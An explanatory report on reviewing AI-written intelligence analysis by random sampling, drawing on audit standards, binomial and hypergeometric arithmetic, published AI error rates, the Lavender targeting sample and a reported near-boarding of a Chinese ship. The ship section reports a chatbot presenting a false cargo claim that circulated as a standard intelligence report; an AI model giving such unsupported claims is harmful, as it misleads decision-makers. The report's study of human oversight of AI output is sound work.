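# Sampling-based quality review of AI-written intelligence analysis

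## How is finished intelligence reviewed, and what changes when AI writes it?

Sampling-based quality review means judging a large body of work by reading a small part of it closely. Auditors, factory inspectors and tax authorities have long worked this way because they face far more invoices, parts and returns than they could check. Intelligence agencies mostly have not, and instead have people, usually several, read each analytic report before it goes out. That was practical while people also wrote the reports, because writing a report takes longer than reading it. AI systems that draft an assessment in minutes remove that limit on how many reports there are to review.

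The reports under review are finished intelligence, which is analysis written for decision-makers rather than raw reporting such as an intercepted call or a satellite image. Officials call one such assessment or report a product. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence in the article *AI and expertise* as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, so they hand over both the sensing and the sense-making to an intelligence service. The sensing produces raw reporting, and the sense-making turns it into finished intelligence. The cabinet secretary or general who receives a product can rarely redo the work, so agencies put a lot of effort into checking it first.

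### The path of a product before release

Suppose an analyst at a US agency has drafted an assessment of whether a foreign governing coalition will last the year. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) gives a rare public account of what happens next. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, produced the paper with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Washington and Canberra.

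The draft first goes through coordination. Other offices with a stake in the subject, such as those that follow the country's economy or demography, check that it reflects current lines of analysis. They also find out whether someone else is already writing the same paper. This takes time, but the finished product will represent the views of an agency or the whole US intelligence community, not just the analyst's.

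Editorial review follows, in one or more layers. The analyst's supervisor checks the draft against community standards and the office's earlier work, and managers further up may do the same. Professional editors work mostly on style, but they may also be the first readers without deep knowledge of the subject, so they are well placed to notice a step in the argument that specialists take for granted. Executives also read some products, depending on the product and its audience. They would presumably read an assessment bound for the president but not a routine update. Besides catching errors, supervisors use their reviews to train staff, and an agency would largely lose this benefit if it stopped reading most drafts.

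In this report, pre-publication review means reading a product before release, with the power to change or stop it. In the US government, the term normally refers to screening for classified material in what current and former staff want to publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a running list of the public directives, includes one from 2024 entitled "Prepublication Reviews".

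For products that people write, review by a person before release seems to be the normal practice. The Special Competitive Studies Project describes review as a stage that analytic products go through and mentions no exempt class. Practitioners at its workshops, with past intelligence failures in mind, defended review as a series of checks. A formal rule is harder to find. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 organisations of the intelligence community, sets the common requirements in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires the head of each agency to ensure that products properly apply the standards. Each agency decides how to do this, and the directive does not require a person to read every product before release. Agencies' internal rules may well require it. But the claim that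 people read nearly everything rests on practitioners' descriptions rather than counts, and short, urgent reports probably get a lighter reading than long papers do.

### Grading after release

Directive 203 also contains nine tradecraft standards, which serve both as guidance for analysts and as the criteria for grading their work later. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, gives the one-word names by which officials know them:

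1. Sourcing: describe the quality and credibility of the sources.
2. Uncertainty: express how likely a judgment is, and explain why it is uncertain.
3. Distinguishing: keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments.
4. Alternatives: assess other plausible explanations.
5. Relevance: address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it.
6. Logic: argue clearly.
7. Consistency: explain any change from earlier judgments.
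8. Accuracy: make the most accurate judgment that the information allows.
9. Visual: use maps, charts and images where they help.

The accuracy standard is awkward to apply because ODNI ties it to the information available at the time. A product can meet the standard and still turn out wrong, and a grader may have to wait for events before judging it at all. Two reviewers also may not apply any of the nine standards in the same way. The standards predate AI-written analysis. ODNI issued the current version in January 2015, and its later amendments dealt with annual training and with the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or politicisation. The Federation of American Scientists list shows no 2026 revision, though it does not record every amendment.

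Congress ordered the grading in 2004, after the attacks of September 11 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to Bishop, ODNI scores a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard. The findings go to Congress, the agencies and the people who train analysts. Each agency must also run its own evaluation programme using the same criteria. Sampling is therefore already an official way of measuring the quality of US intelligence. In its present form it cannot replace review before release, because readers may have acted on a product by the time it is graded.

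The official sample also may not be random. Under Directive 203, ODNI picks particular regions or subjects to review each year, so good scores in a year focused on terrorism, for example, may not carry over to economic analysis. Bishop reports that scores have risen steadily, but some of the critics Bishop cites are unimpressed and see the grades as measuring the output of an outdated production process.

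One small project tried to connect the two kinds of review. Editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and makes maps, wanted to know how much their editing improved quality. They labelled each relevant edit with the tradecraft standard it served, using a checklist adapted from ODNI's scoring guide, so that they could compare the totals with ODNI's grades. Bishop gives no results. An agency would want this kind of record before it stopped reading most of its products, because it would show which faults the reviewers had been removing.

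Review after release can also come very late. The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products, after the President's Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed hundreds of reports from the past decade. The three that the agency released date from 2015, 2020 and 2021. The main charge was political bias, which is hard to judge uncontroversially, especially for a board that advises the president. The CIA did not explain how the board chose the reports, so the 19 cannot be used to calculate an error rate. If the three released papers went through the usual review, their original reviewers approved them, and official correction came between four and eleven years later.

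### What AI already writes

NGA has been the most open about releasing machine-made products. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference in June 2025 that the agency now labels such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label means that no person has touched the product, and it includes a matrix showing which steps a machine carried out, such as extracting information from the image or sending out the result. Whitworth wanted commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know this so they could weigh the risk and ask questions. In effect, the label passes part of the reviewer's job to the reader. Whitworth made an exception for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, where the stakes are high and a person may still need to double-check.

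It is unclear how much of this counts as finished intelligence in the full sense. A machine-made report that a ship is at a certain pier is very different from a judgment about why it is there.

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that the agency had used AI the year before to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing a report written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, drawing on Politico, called it fully autonomous. None of the three outlets identifies the report's subject. They also don't mention whether a person read it before release, which is the most important detail for review.

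Ellis also announced AI "coworkers", which Semafor reports will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They are meant to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, so AI would do some of the checking as well as some of the writing. Defense One reports that Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

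Ellis stressed that people will continue to make the important decisions, The Decoder reports. That leaves open how much they will read. Officials could make every important decision themselves and still rely on assessments of which a colleague had read one in two hundred. The agency's leadership does not intend to wait until such questions are answered. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that Director John Ratcliffe said a risk-free approach does not exist and the CIA has to move fast.

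ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 2025) keeps staff responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject its recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Agencies must also audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected shifts in performance and, where relevant, design it so that staff can meet Directive 203.

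Together, these duties do not require anyone to read every product. On a plain reading, an agency could comply with Directive 505 while releasing assessments that no person had opened. Its head would still have to ensure that those assessments met the nine standards, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without reading at least some of them.

Agencies have published very little about how much AI-written analysis they produce. The nearest figures are NGA's. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) reported that automation had allowed the agency to make 7,500 maps of Latin America in under eight weeks, at 20 minutes a map instead of about two months. One maritime office was categorising 1,100 automated messages a day, and the agency's imagery models were producing millions of detections a day. Whitworth also said the rate of "key" publications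 had risen nearly eightfold over three years, but didn't give the underlying number. None of these figures is a count of assessments with a central judgment that could be wrong. But the maritime messages alone come to about 33,000 a month, which gives some idea of the volumes that become routine once machines do the processing.

### The case for fewer readers

Review is under pressure because it is much slower than machine analysis. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst may now receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination, source validation and approval.

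In 2024, the Special Competitive Studies Project and its Australian partner urged managers to break the analytic workflow into parts and automate some of them. They identified review as a likely place to save time because so many people go over the same text. Workshop participants described editing and review as a core function but called it slow and inefficient. The argument is that if AI helps authors check their own sourcing and reasoning, fewer managers need to check them again and the product reaches its reader sooner. One private-sector participant warned that the jobs of first- and second-line supervisors would need a rethink, since reviewing is a core part of their work.

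Whether this is right depends on how redundant the layers are. If three managers look for the same faults, an agency can drop one of those reviews and lose little. But if another office spots conflicts with its own reporting, the supervisor spots weak logic and the editor spots ambiguous sentences, then each catches faults the others would miss, and an author's self-check may catch none of them. The project provides no data on this. Its practitioners were the more cautious group, and insisted that AI-generated answers to policymakers' questions would have to meet the same standards as human work.

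The two organisations recommended automating parts of the review process, though some private-sector participants thought that machines could eliminate whole phases of it. The organisations did not propose reviewing only a sample of finished products. For AI findings that people cannot verify themselves, they suggested treating the AI like a human source, judging it by its record, and perhaps having people spot-check randomly selected inputs. Checking inputs would not show whether the AI's assessments are any good.

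### A hypothetical agency

To see why an agency might go further and leave most products unread, suppose its AI issues 100,000 assessments a month. This figure and those that follow are invented.

A reviewer who opens the sources behind the main judgments might need two hours per product. At 150 working hours a month per reviewer, reading 500 products a month takes 1,000 hours, or about seven reviewers. Reading all 100,000 takes 200,000 hours, or about 1,330 reviewers. These figures assume one reader per product and no coordination; three readers per product would require about 4,000 people. Even at 20 minutes per product, the agency would need about 220 reviewers, and few of them would have time to open a source.

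So the agency reads 500. Suppose also that 10 of the 100,000 products contain a serious failure, such as a false judgment that a neighbour's army is preparing to attack. The agency does not know this number, but assuming it lets us work out what the seven reviewers would find and miss.

Full review stops bad products and also shows the agency how good its products are. When reviewers sample 500 of 100,000 products, they can correct those 500, and they may learn a good deal about the rest if they chose the sample well. But the other 99,500 go out as the AI wrote them.

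Most of the vocabulary for describing such a scheme comes from auditing, industrial inspection and medicine.

| Term | Meaning | At the hypothetical agency |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed product | A product that breaches the review standard in any way that matters to its reader | An assessment that hides how weak its main source is |
| Serious failure | A flawed product whose central judgment is wrong in a way that could cause a harmful decision | 10 products a month |
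| Error rate | The share of all products that are flawed | Unknown; reviewers try to estimate it |
| Sampling fraction | The share of products that reviewers read | 500 of 100,000, or 0.5% |
| Upper bound | The highest error rate still compatible with a sample at a stated confidence, here 95% | The worst error rate that the 500 readings leave plausible |
| Detection probability | The chance that review catches at least one failure of a given kind | The chance of catching at least one of the 10 |
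| Reviewer sensitivity | The share of flawed products that a reviewer who reads them marks as flawed | 70%, if a reviewer reads ten flawed products and marks seven |
| Reviewer specificity | The share of sound products that a reviewer who reads them passes as sound | 95%, if a reviewer reads 100 sound products and wrongly marks five |
| Risk-based selection | Choosing products for review by their likely error or likely harm instead of by chance alone | Reading more of the assessments that rest on a single source |
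| Stratum | A group of products sampled at its own rate | All products that could trigger military action |
| Common-cause error | A fault in a model, prompt or source that produces the same error in many products | A mistranslated term that recurs in hundreds of assessments |

Under these definitions, an assessment can be wrong without being flawed. If the analysis followed the evidence with proper caution but its judgment turned out to be wrong, the product still met the standard and reviewers were right to pass it. A serious failure requires both a breach of the standard and a wrong central judgment, so a reviewer who has the product and its sources has at least some chance of catching it before the reader acts.

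## What does a random sample reveal about the error rate?

Suppose the agency's reviewers read 500 of the month's 100,000 products and mark ten of them, or 2%, as flawed. Whether the agency can infer that about 2% of the other 99,500 are also flawed depends on how it chose the 500.

If a random number generator chose the products after the AI had finished writing, nothing about a product affected its chance of selection. A badly sourced assessment of a border dispute was as likely to be selected as a sound one on wheat prices. The error rate in the sample may still differ from the rate across all the products, but only by chance, and we can use probability theory to estimate how large the difference is likely to be. We couldn't do this if a manager had picked 500 products that looked interesting, because nobody knows how the error rate of interesting-looking products compares with that of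 the rest.

Auditors make the same distinction. *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), the New Zealand External Reporting Board (XRB)'s adoption of the international standard on audit sampling, lets auditors pick items haphazardly, meaning without any system, but not if they want to apply statistics to the result. It also warns against testing a block of consecutive items, because neighbouring items in a ledger tend to be alike. If an agency read only the first 500 products of each month, its sample would cover roughly the first four hours of that month.

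Even a perfectly random sample covers only the list that the agency drew it from. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of unrecorded purchases, which an auditor cannot find by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, an intelligence agency that samples an AI's reports cannot find a warning that the AI failed to write.

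### How precise are 500 readings?

The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on how many products are read, and hardly at all on what fraction of the total they make up. The usual measure of how far chance moves a sample estimate from the truth is its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of products read. For an error rate of 2% and 500 products read, it is 0.63 percentage points. The total number of products, N, affects the standard error only through a correction factor, √((N − n)/(N − 1)), by which it is multiplied. With 500 products read a month, the factor is 0.975 if the AI issues 10,000 products a month, 0.9975 if it issues 100,000 (one read in two hundred) and 0.99975 if it issues a million.

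An agency with ten times the output therefore needs practically the same sample. The PCAOB tells auditors that the number of items in a population has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small, and the XRB calls the effect negligible. Halving the standard error, however, takes four times as many readings, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

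For low error rates, it is safer to use the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is 3.65%, the true rate at which a sample of 500 would contain ten or fewer flawed products only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is 0.96%, the true rate at which a sample of 500 would contain ten or more only 2.5% of the time. So the agency's best estimate is 2,000 flawed products a month, with a plausible range from about 960 to 3,650. If the agency repeats the exercise every month, at least 95% of its intervals will contain that month's true rate in the long run.

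If reviewers find no errors in the 500 products they read, the estimated error rate is 0%, but the AI may still be making errors. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n products in the sample are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 products the bound is 0.6%, so a sample with no errors found is still compatible with about 600 flawed products a month.

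In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by two language models, one model made no such claims in 512 trials. The exact 95% upper bound on its rate of such claims was 0.58%, almost the same as 3/512. This bound puts the whole 5% of doubt on the high side, whereas the interval for ten flawed products splits it between the two ends.

The table shows what the agency would gain from more reading, at two hours per product.

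| Products read a month | Reviewers needed | 95% interval if 2% of the sample is flawed | Upper bound if none of the sample is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.24% to 7.04% | 3%, or about 3,000 products |
| 500 | 7 | 0.96% to 3.65% | 0.6%, or about 600 products |
| 2,000 | 27 | 1.43% to 2.71% | 0.15%, or about 150 products |
| 8,000 | 107 | 1.70% to 2.33% | 0.04%, or about 40 products |

Combining months tightens the bound with less extra work. Twelve clean months give 6,000 readings and a bound of 0.05%, or 50 products a month, provided the AI stayed the same all year. That is still too loose to show whether the AI produces ten serious failures a month. All these figures also assume that reviewers recognise every flaw in what they read.

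### How auditors use such numbers

Financial auditors routinely use this arithmetic to test controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors, such as requiring a manager to approve each payment. When planning the test, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, which in this example is the highest share of payments without proper approval at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests a rate of 5% or less if the auditor wants a lot of assurance from the sample, and 10% or more if other tests will provide some of it.

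If a sample of 60 payments contains no deviations from the control, PCAOB lets the auditor conclude that the true rate is unlikely to exceed 5%. The rule of three also gives 5% (3/60). With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is too high. PCAOB's example doesn't cover a single deviation, but the exact method gives an upper bound of about 7.7% in that case, which is over the 5% limit.

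A sample just large enough to pass with no deviations will fail with one, so auditors also estimate an expected rate before choosing the sample size. The agency's tolerable rate is 1%. One flawed product in a sample of 500 gives an upper bound of about 0.95%, which passes, and two give 1.25%, which fails. If the AI's true rate is 0.5%, the sample will contain two or more flawed products in about 71% of months, so the agency would usually fail a system that meets its requirement. If the agency read 2,000 products instead, the same system would pass in nearly four months out of five. XRB accordingly calls for larger samples when auditors expect more deviations, and auditors normally skip the test if they expect an unacceptable rate.

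Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from an examination of everything. It can result in failing a good system or passing a bad one, and both standards treat passing a bad one as more serious. An auditor who wrongly trusts a control may sign off false accounts, while one who wrongly distrusts it does extra work and usually discovers the mistake.

When auditors test the amounts in an account, they estimate the total misstatement from a sample rather than trying to find every error. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole account. The auditor then compares that total with the largest misstatement that would be acceptable, and most of the wrong entries may remain in the accounts.

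A deviation can occur without a misstatement. A payment with no record of approval may still be proper, and the PCAOB expects misstatements to be rarer than deviations. Similarly, a product at the agency can be flawed without being a serious failure, and serious failures should be rarer than flawed products. A finding that 2% of products breach the standards therefore does not show that 2% of the judgments are wrong.

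An agency could usefully adopt XRB's rule for auditors straight away, which is to count a sampled item as a deviation if they cannot examine it by any suitable method. Some reviewers will not have clearance to open the sources behind some products. If that happened with 25 of the 500, on top of the ten known to be flawed, the rule would raise the rate from 2% to 7%. Dropping the 25 would give a lower rate, but it could miss any kinds of error particular to highly classified products.

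It would be a mistake for an agency to borrow the auditors' 5%, because an auditor who tolerates missing approvals also has other evidence about the accounts, whereas the agency might have only its sample. PCAOB similarly notes that risk levels from other fields may not suit an audit, which combines many related tests. Auditors also face nonsampling risk, such as overlooking a misstatement in a document they have read. PCAOB's amended paragraph on this risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.

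### Measured error rates for AI-written work

An agency planning its first sample needs a rough idea of the error rate to expect. No agency appears to have published one for AI-written assessments, so the nearest evidence comes from news, research papers and medicine.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 news questions. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found significant sourcing issues in 31% and significant accuracy issues, meaning the answer could materially mislead its reader, in 20%. When minor issues are included, 81% of the answers had a problem.

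One set of answers thus has an error rate of 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on the definition, and reading more answers would not show which definition to use. Experts may also apply the same definition differently. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting, found that experts disagreed over factual claims mostly because some applied the standard more strictly than others. An agency will struggle to interpret the interval for its error rate unless it writes down what counts as flawed before the reading starts.

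The binomial formula would put the 45% within about two percentage points of the truth, but that margin doesn't extend to other questions. The organisers chose the 30 questions from popular searches on topics that the broadcasters had covered, so they are not a random sample of anything larger. Excluding sourcing problems, significant issues appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Intelligence questions look more like the trade war question. The answers also date from May and June 2025 and came from free versions of the tools that are now well out of date. The tools were already improving, as the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's two rounds of testing.

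Newer models still make mistakes even when they are given the source text. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara, dated 22 October 2026, on which the latest models from four US developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

An error rate per claim can look much better than an error rate per product. In *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a software project written entirely by AI, about one checkable fact in 18 was wrong, but one response in four or five contained an error. Two AI models did the grading, and a researcher checked about 400 of their verdicts. If finished assessments each contained 20 such facts, and each fact had an independent one-in-18 chance of being wrong, 68% of the assessments would contain at least one wrong fact. Many of those errors would not matter to the reader, which is why the definition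 of a flawed product includes whether an error matters to the reader.

The automated fact-checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) examined an average of 46 statements in each research report by OpenAI's Deep Research. On average, it judged 35 right and nearly three wrong, and could not determine whether the other eight were right. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a different test of 100 research tasks, in which the best system scored 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for citation quality.

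The worst results are for whole scientific papers. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers, and none of these follow-ups met the standard set by the scientists involved. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the results and reported that only 21 of the 135 AI-written papers had passed the benchmark's integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, and six of the nine agents never passed. Because 15 papers is a small sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's pass rate runs from 45% to 92%.

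A paper failed the integrity check if it missed a single criterion. One typical fault was claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The judge was also an AI model, and the choice of judge greatly affected the results. On 30 of the papers, the first judge passed six and a second AI judge passed 12.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had people trace individual numbers to their sources. They estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were real results from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The equivalent in intelligence analysis would be citing a genuine intercept for something it doesn't show. A reviewer could easily miss that error without opening the source.

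They also calculated an exact interval for 85 numerical claims but cautioned that it ignored clustering, the tendency of claims from the same paper to be right or wrong together. For their main estimates, they resampled whole papers instead. Similarly, an agency that checked ten claims in each of 500 products should not treat the results as 5,000 independent observations.

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) let an automated system write 166 research papers and recruited volunteers to review them. The volunteers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers they read, or 28%. The study's weak point is that the volunteers chose which papers to review, and nobody reviewed the other 26. If the volunteers' judgments were right, the rate for all 166 is between 23% (if none of the 26 had a problem) and 39% (if all of them did). A random sample would reduce the need for such worst-case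 guesses.

A medical study comes closest to the agency's task. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed blind 100 of the 14,274 claims that an AI pipeline had accepted as correct, and found five wrong. The sample over-represented claims that a second AI had disputed. After correcting for this, the estimated error rate was 3.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. The review therefore showed that the pipeline had accepted some wrong claims but left their number uncertain, with an estimate of 452 and a range from 95 to 963.

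These rates vary too much to average, but none is low enough to justify planning for a rate near zero. At higher rates, 500 readings work well. If 100 of the 500 were flawed, the interval would run from roughly 17% to 24%, and few decisions about the AI would depend on where in that range the true rate lay.

### The Lavender sample

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army used a random sample of an AI system's output to decide how far to trust it. The system, also called Lavender, reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. It produced names rather than written assessments, but the problem of review was similar.

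According to a passage of the investigation reposted by the polling website iSideWith, the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets. They found it 90% accurate at identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. Common Dreams, summarising the investigation, reports that Lavender marked 37,000 people in the first weeks.

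A 10% error rate among the 37,000 people marked would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked. The sample size, "several hundred", is vague but enough for a rough interval. Thirty errors in 300 would give an error rate between about 7% and 14%, or 2,500 to 5,200 people. Fifty in 500 would give about 7.5% to 13%, or 2,800 to 4,800. Both ranges assume that the sample came from the same list as the 37,000, or one very like it, and that the staff who checked it judged correctly. The ranges are for people wrongly marked, not people wrongly killed. The staff checked only people Lavender had marked, so the sample also can't be used to estimate how many Hamas members it missed.

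According to the investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. This later check could not correct the errors that the sample had measured. One of the investigation's sources, quoted by Common Dreams, said that most mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Most of those people were presumably male and would have passed the check.

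The Israeli military disputes this picture. It replied that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions about targets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). This reply concerns the review after the sample, not the 10% figure. The figure rests on the magazine's sources, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims without access to the systems. People who cite the figure tend to leave this caution out. In Harding's *AI at war in Iran*, a March 2026 article for The National, an expert at the think tank Chatham House cites the 10% as something "we do know".

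If the reported account is right, the army's random sample of several hundred people was large enough to show that Lavender had probably misidentified thousands of those it marked. A sample ten times larger would have changed the estimate only a little. The army still had to decide whether the error rate was acceptable, which statistics alone could not settle. A 10% error rate might be fine for a list of people whose files an analyst should read next, but it is far more serious when the list is used to bomb people in their homes.

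Auditors set the tolerable error rate while planning the test, which makes it harder to accept whatever rate they find. Where they judge that no sampling risk is justified, the PCAOB requires them to examine every item. Under that rule, an army that regarded one wrongful killing as intolerable would have to check every name properly, even if the sample had found no errors.

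## How likely is a sample to catch a rare, serious failure?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length. According to the CNN article, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air before officials examined the report more closely. The officials found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

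Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified intercepts to answer. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other report.

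Neither Schuler nor The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) mentions any review before the report circulated, so a supervisor may have missed the error, or none may have looked. The whole account rests on four unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not determine what the ship was carrying.

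Officials found this error because they went back to the intelligence behind one report just before acting on it. A random sample would have included that report only by chance. If it had been one of the hypothetical agency's 100,000 products that month, reviewers would have had a one in 200 chance of reading it.

### The chance of catching at least one

We assume for now that reviewers recognise every serious failure they read, so the probability of detecting one depends only on which products the random sample includes.

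Let N be the number of products issued, n the number read and D the number of serious failures. The reviewers miss every failure if all n of their products come from the N − D others. Dividing the number of such samples by the number of all possible samples gives the chance of a complete miss, so the detection probability is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies when nobody reads the same product twice.

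A simpler formula is accurate enough here. Each failure has a chance f = n/N of being in the sample, where f is the sampling fraction. If D is small compared with N, the chance that the sample misses all D failures is very close to (1 − f)^D, so the detection probability is about 1 − (1 − f)^D. If reviewers read 500 of 100,000 products, f is 0.005. With ten failures, the chance of missing them all is 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance of catching at least one.

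The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of failures. Using the exact formula changes each detection probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Serious failures among 100,000 products | Chance of catching at least one with 500 readings | Average wait for the first catch | Readings a month for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1 month | 300 |
| 100 | 39% | 2.5 months | 2,950 |
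| 10 | 4.9% | 20 months | 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 months | 95,000 |

The agency would need about 25,900 readings to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of its ten failures in a given month. At two hours each, that would occupy about 345 reviewers instead of seven. If the agency keeps reading 500, it will wait about 20 months on average for its first catch, and by then its AI will have issued about 200 serious failures. The wait could vary widely, with an even chance of a catch within 14 months but about a one in 20 chance of none in five years.

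An agency that can wait longer to catch a failure needs fewer reviewers. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure in a year, it would have to read about 2,470 products a month, which takes 33 reviewers. The agency might be able to afford that, but if it reviews products after release, the failure it catches could be eleven months old.

The formula holds whether or not the failures are related, because the chance comes from the selection of products. Ten failures about ten different countries are exactly as hard to catch as ten about the same ship. The detection probability depends roughly on the sample size multiplied by the failure rate. If an agency's AI output grows to a million products a month, with the same failure rate and the same 500 readings, the detection probability stays at 4.9%, but 100 serious failures go out each month instead of ten.

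### What a clean month shows

If there are ten serious failures a month, the agency will find none of them in about 95% of months. Its managers may mistake a run of such months for evidence that serious failures don't happen.

Suppose reviewers initially think it equally likely that the AI produces 100 serious failures a month or ten. The chance of a clean monthly sample is 61% in the first case and 95% in the second. By Bayes' rule, one clean month should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 61%. Twelve clean months should raise it above 99%, so reviewers can distinguish the two rates with a year of sampling.

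Sampling is much worse at distinguishing ten serious failures a month from none. If the AI produces ten a month, there is still a 55% chance that sampling will catch none of them in a full year. Managers who initially thought ten and zero equally likely should put the chance of zero at only about 65% after a year without a catch.

### Catching one is not catching all

A detection probability of 95% means a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, so most failures could still go undetected. Even if the agency read 25,900 products, it would catch between two and three of the ten failures on average, and seven or more would usually reach their readers. The chance of catching all ten would be less than one in 700,000. For a 95% chance of catching them all, reviewers would have to read about 99,500 of the 100,000 products.

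With 500 readings, the sample stops 0.5% of serious failures on average. If ten occur each month, that is about six of the 1,200 that occur over ten years. The sample is therefore almost useless as a filter, and its value depends on what the agency does after catching a failure. A single failure might lead investigators to a fault that they can repair everywhere.

Auditors use discovery sampling when they expect to find no cases of a problem but would treat a single case as important, such as a forged invoice or a payment to an invented employee. The auditor chooses a confidence level and a critical rate, which is the lowest rate of the problem that the sample should be able to reveal. The sample must be large enough to contain at least one case, with the chosen confidence, if the true rate is at or above the critical rate. For a payroll of 10,000 payments, a critical rate of 1% and 95% confidence,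 the auditor needs to sample just under 300 payments.

If none of the sampled payments is fraudulent, the auditor concludes that fraud probably affects fewer than 1% of payments. If one is, the auditor investigates instead of estimating a rate, for example by looking at every payment the same clerk approved. In an ordinary test of controls, the auditor can accept some deviations.

Discovery sampling suits payroll fraud because it tends to repeat. An invented employee draws a salary every month, so a year's records contain at least twelve false payments that a sample could catch. A clerk who steals only once leaves a single false entry, which a sample will probably miss.

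The agency can also use the method in reverse, to work out how common a failure must be for its 500 readings to catch it. By the rule of three, they give a 95% chance of catching a kind of failure that affects about 600 products a month or more. The sample would probably catch a mistranslated term that corrupts 600 assessments in the first month, but it would probably miss a misread manifest that corrupts only one, unless the agency chose its sample by risk or checked products before anyone acted on them.

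### A fault in nearly every file

An audit of the FBI shows that a small sample can reveal a widespread fault. To put someone in the United States under surveillance in a national security case, the FBI applies to a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Because the suspect has no lawyer there to dispute the facts, the FBI has since 2001 required the case agent to keep a "Woods file" with a document to support every factual statement in the application. A supervisor must check the file and sign a form confirming that the support is there.

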